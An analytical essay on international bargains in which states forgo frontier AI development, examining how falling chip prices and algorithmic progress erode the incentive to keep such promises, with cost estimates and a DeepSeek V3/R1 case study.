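# Falling costs of reaching frontier AI capability and the incentive to abandon restraint

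## What a state gives up when it forgoes frontier AI

Researchers in AI governance have proposed bargains in which some states accept limits on building the most capable AI systems, and other states give them money, computing power, access to existing models and perhaps military protection in return. The strictest limit would be a promise not to build such systems at all. It is hard to decide how much compensation would be enough for that promise, because the state has to keep it for years while the cost of building the systems changes. As chips get cheaper, training methods improve and latecomers learn from the leaders, a level of performance that only a handful of companies could afford in one year may be within reach of a middling power a few years later, though matching whoever leads by then can cost more than it did before. A government could sign in good faith, keep the same aims, and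 still find five years later that breaking the promise looks attractive.

### What frontier AI takes to build

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date, so the term refers to different systems each year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then and is far behind the frontier now. A fixed capability, by contrast, is a level of performance held constant over time, such as that of the best model of 2023. A state that wants to catch up may aim for either, and the two have very different costs.

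Developers train these systems by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at 2×10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times more. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about seven and a half months to do the computation for GPT-4.

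Belfield counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if it uses more training compute than any earlier model and may endanger national security. Regulators have also used compute, commonly setting 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, whereas people often discover what a model can do only once it exists. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As methods improve, developers need fewer operations to get the same performance, so a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it.

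Money is the most visible barrier to entry. In September 2024, Belfield expected single training runs to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions after that. He thought a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030, using tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. Chips are a separate barrier, because even a buyer with enough money needs a company willing to sell. Many steps of the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, while each dual-use good on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

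Know-how is harder to count. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists technical talent and information about training procedures among the resources a developer needs, along with data and computing power. As of January 2025, the report classed mainly the United States and China as "frontier AI states" and noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to reach the frontier.

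Belfield infers from this concentration that international governance can focus on five to ten companies. He acknowledges that some developments would undermine this inference, such as large algorithmic improvements or training methods that spread the work over many sites. I think that caveat matters more for a treaty than for a domestic rule, because a national regulator can revise a compute threshold whenever methods improve, but states that have written one into an agreement must renegotiate it.

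### The proposed exchange

In *Chips for Peace*, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that the United States and its democratic allies could use their lead in AI much as President Eisenhower used the American lead in nuclear technology. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" address to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower offered help with the technology's peaceful uses while trying to contain its dangers. Members of O'Keefe's coalition would regulate AI at home and prevent the spread of harmful or high-risk capabilities. They would also share the benefits of AI, giving other states a reason to join and some compensation for the burden of regulation.

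Dennis and colleagues examine the benefits in more detail. Much of their interest is in development and the technological independence of poorer countries, but they also discuss a geopolitical use, in which states would get the benefits only if they complied with safety protocols. They sort the possible benefits into development resources (computing power, data, talent, training methods), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. Any serious offer should also include security guarantees, which their scheme doesn't cover. A government may want frontier AI mainly for defence, and an ally's protection could replace part of what it gives up.

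For a promise of restraint, the important differences between these benefits are whether the giver can stop them and whether they help the recipient build the frontier AI it has renounced. Chips shipped to the recipient's own data centres do badly on both counts, because the recipient keeps them after a quarrel and can use them to train models. The giver can more easily monitor and cut off rented time on computers in its own territory. Access to a model through an API (a connection over which users send requests to a model on the developer's own servers) can end in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a model whose weights the recipient has already downloaded. Cash is flexible, so the recipient could spend it on chips.

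In Belfield's version of the bargain, the "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Access to chips would be the reward for complying, and the agency could penalise a state by withholding certification. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended a softer approach, in which the US government would support other countries' access to useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. Those countries would not have to promise anything in return. For the Gulf states, CNAS recommended continuing work on data centres, with safeguards to keep those states from overtaking the American lead in computing power.

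Most of these proposals would not require states to give up frontier development entirely. Members in O'Keefe's proposal accept regulation and non-proliferation, and importers in Belfield's accept certification. A government that did give it up would presumably demand more in return, perhaps including a say in how the states compensating it use their own systems.

Dennis and colleagues also list reasons why benefit sharing might fail, some of which bear directly on restraint. Benefits may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through ordinary markets, in which case a state would be giving up frontier AI in exchange for things it could soon have bought. Sharing may also spread dangerous capabilities. And a powerful state may use the benefits for coercion, since the same threat of withdrawal that gives the recipient a reason to maintain its restraint can be used to pressure it on unrelated matters.

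### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No such bargain is in force. The United States and China, whose restraint would matter most, have an official dialogue on AI, but its stated subjects are testing, accidents and misuse. Neither government has announced a commitment to forgo frontier development or an offer to pay the other to forgo it.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026 (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and said the dialogue would meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China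 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

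The most concrete result since then came from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Bessent said they agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The next scheduled meeting is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

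American policy on computing power currently conflicts with the proposed exchange. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump told reporters that his administration would not let American companies build data centres overseas, and said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he does block overseas data centres, one of the main benefits in O'Keefe's and Belfield's proposals will be much harder to deliver.

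China is courting some of the states that might otherwise accept an American offer. Xi has promised to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). As the article describes them, neither offer requires restraint in return. This worsens the redundancy problem, since a rival supplier may provide without conditions what the states offering a bargain want to trade for a promise of restraint. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so an American-led bargain looks unlikely for now.

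### The renounced option and the comparison a state can make

A state that promises not to develop frontier AI in exchange for benefits from other states mainly gives up the option to develop it at a time of its own choosing. It may not have planned to use that option soon. A country with few chips and no leading laboratory loses little in the first year of an agreement, but the promise also covers the tenth year, when it might be able to afford the same project. The other states provide the benefits in return for the state giving up this option, and the option's value at signing is a poor guide to its value later.

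The paying states can compensate the forgoing state in two ways. One-off compensation, such as a cash transfer or a shipment of chips, arrives in full at or near signing and cannot be taken back. Continuing compensation, such as annual payments, metered access to a model or a defence guarantee, arrives over time and stops if the forgoing state breaks its promise (reneges). Many real packages would mix the two.

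At any date the forgoing state can work out roughly whether reneging would pay. It starts from what the capability would be worth to it, allowing for the chance that the attempt fails or that other states stop it midway. From that it subtracts:

- the catch-up cost, meaning what it would have to spend to reach the capability, starting now;
- the penalties it expects, such as sanctions, a chip embargo or an attack on its data centres, each weighted by how likely it is;
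- the continuing compensation it would lose.

A state has a material reason to renege if the benefits of doing so exceed the costs. One-off compensation doesn't affect this comparison because the state keeps it either way, which is a problem for any deal that pays everything at signing. The cost of catching up to a fixed capability tends to fall every year as chips and methods improve. If nothing else changes, reneging therefore becomes more attractive over time, even if compliance was the better choice at signing.

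In practice other things do change, and some of the changes favour the agreement. A government that fears losing control of powerful AI, or fears an accident, will value the capability less, and may even see it as a net harm. Breaking the promise may also damage a state's reputation and make its other treaties harder to negotiate. A state that expects the cost to halve soon may prefer to renege later, even if reneging is already worthwhile. A few years of compliance are therefore rather weak evidence that a state intends to comply for good.

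### A general halt and one-sided restraint

All of these terms depend on what other states do. In a general halt, every state stops frontier development, while in one-sided restraint the forgoing state stops and the paying states continue. O'Keefe's coalition is closer to one-sided restraint, since its leading members would keep their technological lead. So is another of Belfield's proposals, a joint project by the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training runs.

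Under a general halt the frontier stops moving, so matching it means reaching a fixed capability. That keeps getting cheaper as long as people keep improving chips and software for other purposes, although the decline in cost probably slows once the leaders stop publishing new methods and releasing new models to imitate. A state would have much to gain from reneging, because secretly pushing somewhat past the frozen level would make it the world leader, at least until others restarted their own programmes. It is also unclear who should pay whom, because the states with the most advanced programmes would give up the most.

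If a state holds back from frontier AI while others continue, and later abandons that restraint, it can aim for a fixed level of capability or try to match the leaders. A fixed level gets cheaper to reach, partly because the leaders keep producing research to read and models to copy. Matching the leaders may get more expensive as they advance. The value of reaching a fixed level depends on what the state wants it for. In a military rivalry, the best model of 2026 might be nearly useless against an opponent with the best model of 2030. But a model that can help with drug discovery, or with breaking into poorly defended computers, stays largely useful for those tasks even when better models exist elsewhere.

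One-sided restraint also makes the forgoing state depend on partners who grow stronger while it does not. They will have more to share and be better able to detect and punish a breach, but they may eventually no longer need to pay for its restraint. A forgoing state that expects this has a reason to keep its engineers employed and its data centres running on permitted work, so that it could restart quickly if the payments stopped. The paying states would have trouble telling this precaution from preparation to break the agreement.

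## How cheaper chips and better methods cut the cost of a fixed capability

For a single training run, the cost of reaching a fixed capability depends on two quantities:

*training cost = training compute needed ÷ training compute bought per dollar*

Chipmakers increase the compute a dollar buys, and researchers reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. A state that has renounced frontier AI gains from both even if it does no AI research. GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ operations to train. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Buyers paid about $26,000 for one in 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If training achieves 40% of peak speed and the chip lasts four years, each dollar buys about 2×10¹⁸ operations, and training GPT-4 would use up about $10 million worth of H100s.

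### What a dollar of chips buys

Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation as the company's P100 did in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as fast. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance, a gain of about 1.5 times a year over nine years. Epoch multiplies each chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles, so a chip doesn't score higher just for doing less precise arithmetic.

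Average performance per dollar across all chips sold from 2023 to 2025 rose at nearly the same rate, 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. A single new generation of chips can therefore cut the catch-up cost much faster than the average suggests. Earlier Epoch data showed a slower trend of about 1.3 times a year, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) still used that figure. After ten years, a dollar buys 14 times as much performance at the slower rate and 58 times as much at the faster one.

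Some buyers get much more performance per dollar than others. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's high profit margin. An outside buyer has to pay a supplier's margin, and a supplier with few competitors can charge more as its chips improve, keeping part of the gain. A state in a hurry to break an agreement would be badly placed to negotiate a lower price.

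Export controls make a larger difference. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to comply with American export limits. In the third quarter of 2025, the H20 offered about one seventh of the GB300's performance per dollar. At an improvement rate of 1.5 times a year, that gap equals almost five years of progress. Epoch's measure may exaggerate the gap, because it ignores memory speed, where the H20 is comparatively strong, and because prices in restricted markets are especially uncertain. Still, a state without access to the best chips may follow the same trend from a much worse starting point.

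Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025 and keeps one price for most chips. If the shortage of memory chips that began around that time has raised the price of AI chips, the series would not show it. The series also leaves out rental prices, and a state without large data centres would probably rent at first. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, cites a training run that used eight H100s for three hours and cost $73, or about $3 per chip-hour. Spread over four years, the purchase price of an H100 comes to 74 cents an hour. The difference covers servers, electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. At $3 an hour, the computation for GPT-4 would cost about $42 million instead of $10 million. Rents can also rise when demand exceeds supply, even while newer chips deliver more performance per dollar.

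### Estimating how fast methods improve

To measure progress in methods properly, researchers would have to train models with old and new methods at the same large scale. That costs too much, so most estimate progress from published models instead. But developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) tend to become useless within a year or two because the best models get nearly everything right.

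*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. It fits a statistical model to the results of over 200 language models on standard text-prediction tests, separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the compute needed to about a third each year, halving it roughly every eight months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems, so the estimate is less useful as a forecast than as a record of past progress.

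The estimate is uncertain even as a description of the past. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that the contributions of methods and compute are hard to separate because developers adopted better methods at the same time as they bought more compute. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that the statistical model treats every laboratory's methods as equally good at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the model can attribute the effect of one to the other. Correcting for this could make the estimated progress faster or slower, perhaps as much as nine times slower.

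Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the short life of benchmarks by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the difficulty of the test. Overlapping results then link models that never took the same test. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, which came out in 2025, has 2.65. They related capability to compute by the equation

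*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share methods and data, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays fixed, the compute needed can then fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

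Small errors in *k* have a large effect because it divides the exponent. Ho and colleagues had only three usable model families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Two families imply that needs fall by a factor of 4 or 5 each year, and the third implies a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The study also left out models trained on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). This exclusion makes sense for studying how methods improve at the frontier, but a state trying to catch up would be glad to use distillation.

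In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated more directly how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. He divided models from 2023 to 2025 into capability levels, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model at that level, and used the slope to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average using weights he chose himself was close to 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

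This is probably the most relevant measure for a state forgoing frontier AI, since it tracks the cheapest demonstrated way to reach a fixed capability level by any means, including copying. It is also very noisy, and some of the lines pass through only two or three models. The estimated annual fall is about 30,000-fold at one capability level and about 2-fold at another.

Critics suspected that the result depended on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had reputedly used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A trend line that starts from an inefficiently trained model drops steeply as soon as a more efficient one reaches the same level. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got a weighted average of 44, with the median still at 16, and the critic who had raised the point withdrew it.

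The scatter in the results was harder to answer. Scher agreed that nobody should put much trust in a particular number, but even the lower results were mostly above 3. He also accepted the critics' point that newer models may score higher because developers train with the benchmarks in mind, or because test questions have leaked into the training data. Another complaint was that newer "reasoning" models do more computation for each answer, so some of the cost has moved from training to use. Scher thought this mattered little, because the cost of a dangerous task is usually small compared with what a determined actor can afford. His argument is strong for a state that wants a few valuable results, such as ways into an enemy's computers, but weaker for one that wants to run the model across its whole economy.

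The two sides' estimates ended up fairly close. When they were in effect asked to bet on how far the compute needed for one capability level would fall over the next year, Scher guessed a factor of 20 and his main critic guessed about 13. Both thought a factor of 3 was too low.

Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 and 2025 estimates, reviewed the field for Epoch AI in February 2026. He called the evidence shoddy and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He believed the rate was severalfold a year mainly because different approaches all gave a rate of that size. He also compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that took about the same training compute and does far better on a broad exam of academic subjects. The comparison implies a rate of twofold to fivefold a year. The agreement between studies is weaker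 evidence than it appears, however, because Ho helped produce several of them and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch's database.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If methods became 10 times as efficient each year, those behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. Part of the explanation may be that some improvements save a larger share of the compute in bigger training runs.

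Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. After adding published estimates for several changes they had not tested, they still got a factor of less than 100, compared with the 22,000 that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023.

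They found most of the missing gain by comparing two designs at increasing scales. The older design, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all current language models use, can process the words in parallel during training. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extended the trend to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and got a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a correction that developers adopted in 2022, contributed another factor of 3.7 by increasing the training data in step with the size of the model.

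On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That progress totals a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year. The 2024 study's figure is 6.5 times as large, and the difference might come from better data, errors in the extrapolation or improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't cover.

The older statistical estimates may overstate how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, because some of the gains they measure depend on scale. Suppose that every developer had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then stopped improving its methods, while still building larger models each year. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing, so a study that used the LSTM as its baseline would have reported steady progress. In one such calculation, Gundlach and colleagues get growth of 63%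 a year relative to the LSTM and zero relative to the Transformer. A state that wants the equivalent of GPT-4 would gain nothing from that kind of progress, because it already has the Transformer and its target does not change. Scher's method avoids this particular error because it tracks the compute that developers actually used to reach the same level.

The experiments behind this argument used very small models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's review notes that the results rest on extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of compute. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the figure of 352 considerably. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar pattern in another set of small models. Together, techniques that help at every size cut the compute needed by up to 3.5 times. Techniques they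 expected to help at scale harmed the smallest models and had roughly no net effect on larger ones. This fits the theory but doesn't show the large gains it predicts.

If the theory is right, a poor state gains less from new methods than a rich one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have improved efficiency by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to hardware. A state forgoing frontier AI would then need access to a large data centre to benefit from most of the efficiency gains others had discovered.

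### How much of the gain is better data

Researchers' estimates of "algorithmic" progress also include gains from better training data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains came from data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and increasingly to text that other models wrote for training. He grants that new model designs and training techniques have started to contribute more, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But he says reinforcement learning began to work partly because better data had made the starting models good enough to learn that way.

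Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better training recipes from that of better data by crossing recipes and datasets from different dates. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model of the mid-2020s. The datasets run from a collection of about 9 billion tokens (word fragments), based on links that Reddit users had liked, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger 2025 collection whose text was chosen for usefulness by a trained classifier. The datasets made more difference than the recipes, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude from this that the work on models mattered much less.

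Data and scale-dependence can both be part of the explanation. In a review, Ho leans towards data as the reason models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, so it is difficult to explain a factor of thousands by web filtering alone. Synthetic text and distillation could contribute more.

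A state trying to catch up can download open datasets and save compute at almost no cost. Expert-written problems and simulated tasks for reinforcement learning are more expensive and harder to obtain. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and keep much of it private. When a developer uses such data to reduce compute, part of the apparent saving is spending moved from chips to data.

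### From $1 billion to $10 million

Suppose that the gains from chips and methods multiply, and that both continue at a constant rate. If compute per dollar rises *h* times a year and the compute needed falls *m* times a year, the cost of the run falls *h × m* times a year. The time it takes for a $1 billion run to fall to $10 million is then

*years = ln(100) ÷ ln(h × m)*

With chips at 1.5 times a year, the published estimates for methods give very different answers.

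| Yearly gain from methods (*m*) | Basis | Combined yearly fall in cost | Years from $1 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No progress in methods | 1.5 times | 11.4 |
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.5 times | 3.1 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 9 times | 2.1 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 15 times | 1.7 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 24 times | 1.4 |
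| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 90 times | 1.0 |

Even the 3.1 years in the second row is shorter than one term of many governments. With cheaper chips alone, the same fall in cost takes over a decade (top row), so the speed depends heavily on better methods.

The whole cost of reaching a fixed capability can be tracked over time in one real case, GPT-2. OpenAI's training run for it in 2019 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, the $73 run on eight H100s trained nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or 2.5 per year. At that rate, the cost of a $1 billion run would fall to $10 million in five years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to software that uses the chips more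 efficiently and 8 to better data, but these are guesses made to fit the total.

Progress in this case was therefore slower than any published estimate in the table would suggest, possibly because GPT-2 is so small. Improvements that need scale would help little at that size, and nanochat's score leaves out most of what post-training has added to modern models. Applying the rate of 2.5 times a year directly to a GPT-4-class system would be a mistake, but extrapolating Scher's figure of 60 over several years would be equally risky because it comes from a short period of unusually fast change.

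Multiplying the two rates can also count the same gain twice. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about 4 times a year. The sceptical essay suggests that his figure may include work that keeps larger groups of chips running at their usual efficiency, or adapts training to features of new chips. If so, multiplying it by hardware progress would count some of that work again. The essay's own estimate of the gain from core learning methods since 2018, excluding the Transformer, is less than a factor of 10 in total, or about 30% a year. It treats data separately, so this isn't an alternative estimate of the full decline in cost.

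Even an accurate figure for the final run would understate what a state has to spend. Developers do many smaller runs first, some of which fail. The state would also have to hire engineers, obtain data and pay for post-training. If it used distillation, somebody would already have paid to train the stronger model, a cost that studies of training compute usually ignore. Chips bought for the run also need a power supply, cooling and a network. Some of these costs fall over time, but there is no reason to expect salaries to fall at the same rate as the price of compute, and they may well make up most of the total when the run itself costs only $10 million.

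### What would continue under a general halt

These trends come from a period when companies raced to build larger models. Under a general halt, nobody could try new methods on a frontier training run. Progress in making a fixed capability cheaper would then depend on what researchers can learn from small experiments.

Barnett examined how much compute such research has needed. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, then used the original papers to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. A cap equal to the compute for GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Eight H100s cost about $200,000 in 2025, so this would be a very strict cap.

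The Transformer would have fallen well within both limits. The experiments in the original paper took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

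Barnett's count could err in either direction. Papers report the experiments that worked, so he missed the compute used in failed experiments and in later tests that showed an innovation still helped in large models. He could study only models whose developers had published their methods. His count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. However, researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for improvements that suit small compute budgets. A cap might even steer them towards improvements that make the cap cheaper to evade.

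Josephson (2025), who worked with Sanderson and colleagues, expects hardware limits to have more effect. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, he argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. One of his examples is multi-query attention, a way to save memory. Researchers first tried it in 2019 on models too small to benefit much, and it became important only as models grew. Chinchilla scaling also supports his argument, because researchers had to train a series of large models to discover that the earlier rule was wrong. If a halt had begun in 2020, that discovery might have come much later or not at all.

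Tom Davidson, who researches how AI might speed up its own development, counters that scientists can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the level of the cap. A treaty that stopped only the largest training runs would leave experiments on hundreds of chips legal, and on either view those experiments would still produce useful results. A reader reviewing *Revisiting algorithmic progress* similarly complains that proposals for a pause in AI training nearly always target very large runs, while research on methods uses many small ones.

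Caps on compute may have more effect as research uses more of it. Among innovations that needed significant compute, Barnett found that the number of operations grew about 2.5 times a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1 times. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s and, where the operations were not negligible, 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap at that level would start to slow research, even though it would be only a tenth to a hundredth of the compute that developers used for frontier models in 2025. Governments that want to slow the decline in catch-up costs would therefore have to restrict work well below the frontier.

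Past research is only indirect evidence about a halt, because the researchers in Barnett's sample knew that somebody would soon try their ideas at full scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly distinguishes the questions that available data can answer from the question of most interest, which is how far methods could improve with the world's total compute held constant. Under a halt, progress from methods seems most likely to slow, perhaps to nearer 2 times a year than 10. With chips still improving at 1.5 times a year, even that slower rate would cut the cost of a $1 billion run to $10 million in about four years.

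Chip progress might also slow. Nvidia and its rivals fund each new generation of chips largely from sales to companies that build and run AI, and a halt to frontier training would remove some of that demand. But companies would presumably keep buying chips to run their existing models, so manufacturers would still have a strong reason to improve their chips.

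## What DeepSeek and later followers showed about catching up

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory founded in 2023, released two models around the turn of 2025 that came close to the best American ones. By its own account, the chip time for both final training runs would have cost less than $6 million to rent. DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, and few latecomers have described how they caught up in such detail. A government estimating the cost of abandoning a promise of restraint would probably study this case first, and would need to know what the $6 million covered.

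### How V3 and R1 work

V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In its "mixture of experts" design, part of the network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks (the experts) and leaves the rest idle. Training it therefore takes roughly as much computation per token as training a 37-billion-parameter model. But the network may keep sending tokens to the same experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them are underused. Developers used to penalise uneven use during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a simpler correction: after every training step, DeepSeek slightly lowered the selection score of each overloaded expert and raised that of each underloaded one.

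DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which saves time and memory, and scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating. The scheduling was important because the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has slower connections between chips. Much of the design had precedents. Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and Mixtral, a language model of this kind, was well known by January 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture was unsurprising, at least in hindsight. DeepSeek had also tested its main design choices in an earlier model, V2.

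R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, the version that exists before post-training. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Training then made the better answers more likely, according to the formula

*advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

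If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The older standard method needs a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that model.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a first version trained only in this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for o1, the OpenAI model that had introduced this kind of reasoning a few months earlier. On short factual questions, R1 got 30% right, compared with 47% for o1.

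### What the cost figures include

DeepSeek measured V3's training in GPU-hours, meaning one chip working for one hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training lasted less than two months on the company's cluster of 2,048 H800s.

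The rent is only a way to put a price on chip time. Buying 2,048 chips at $26,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, would cost about $53 million, excluding servers, a network and a building. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says its cost estimate excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The estimate also leaves out salaries, since it covers only chip time.

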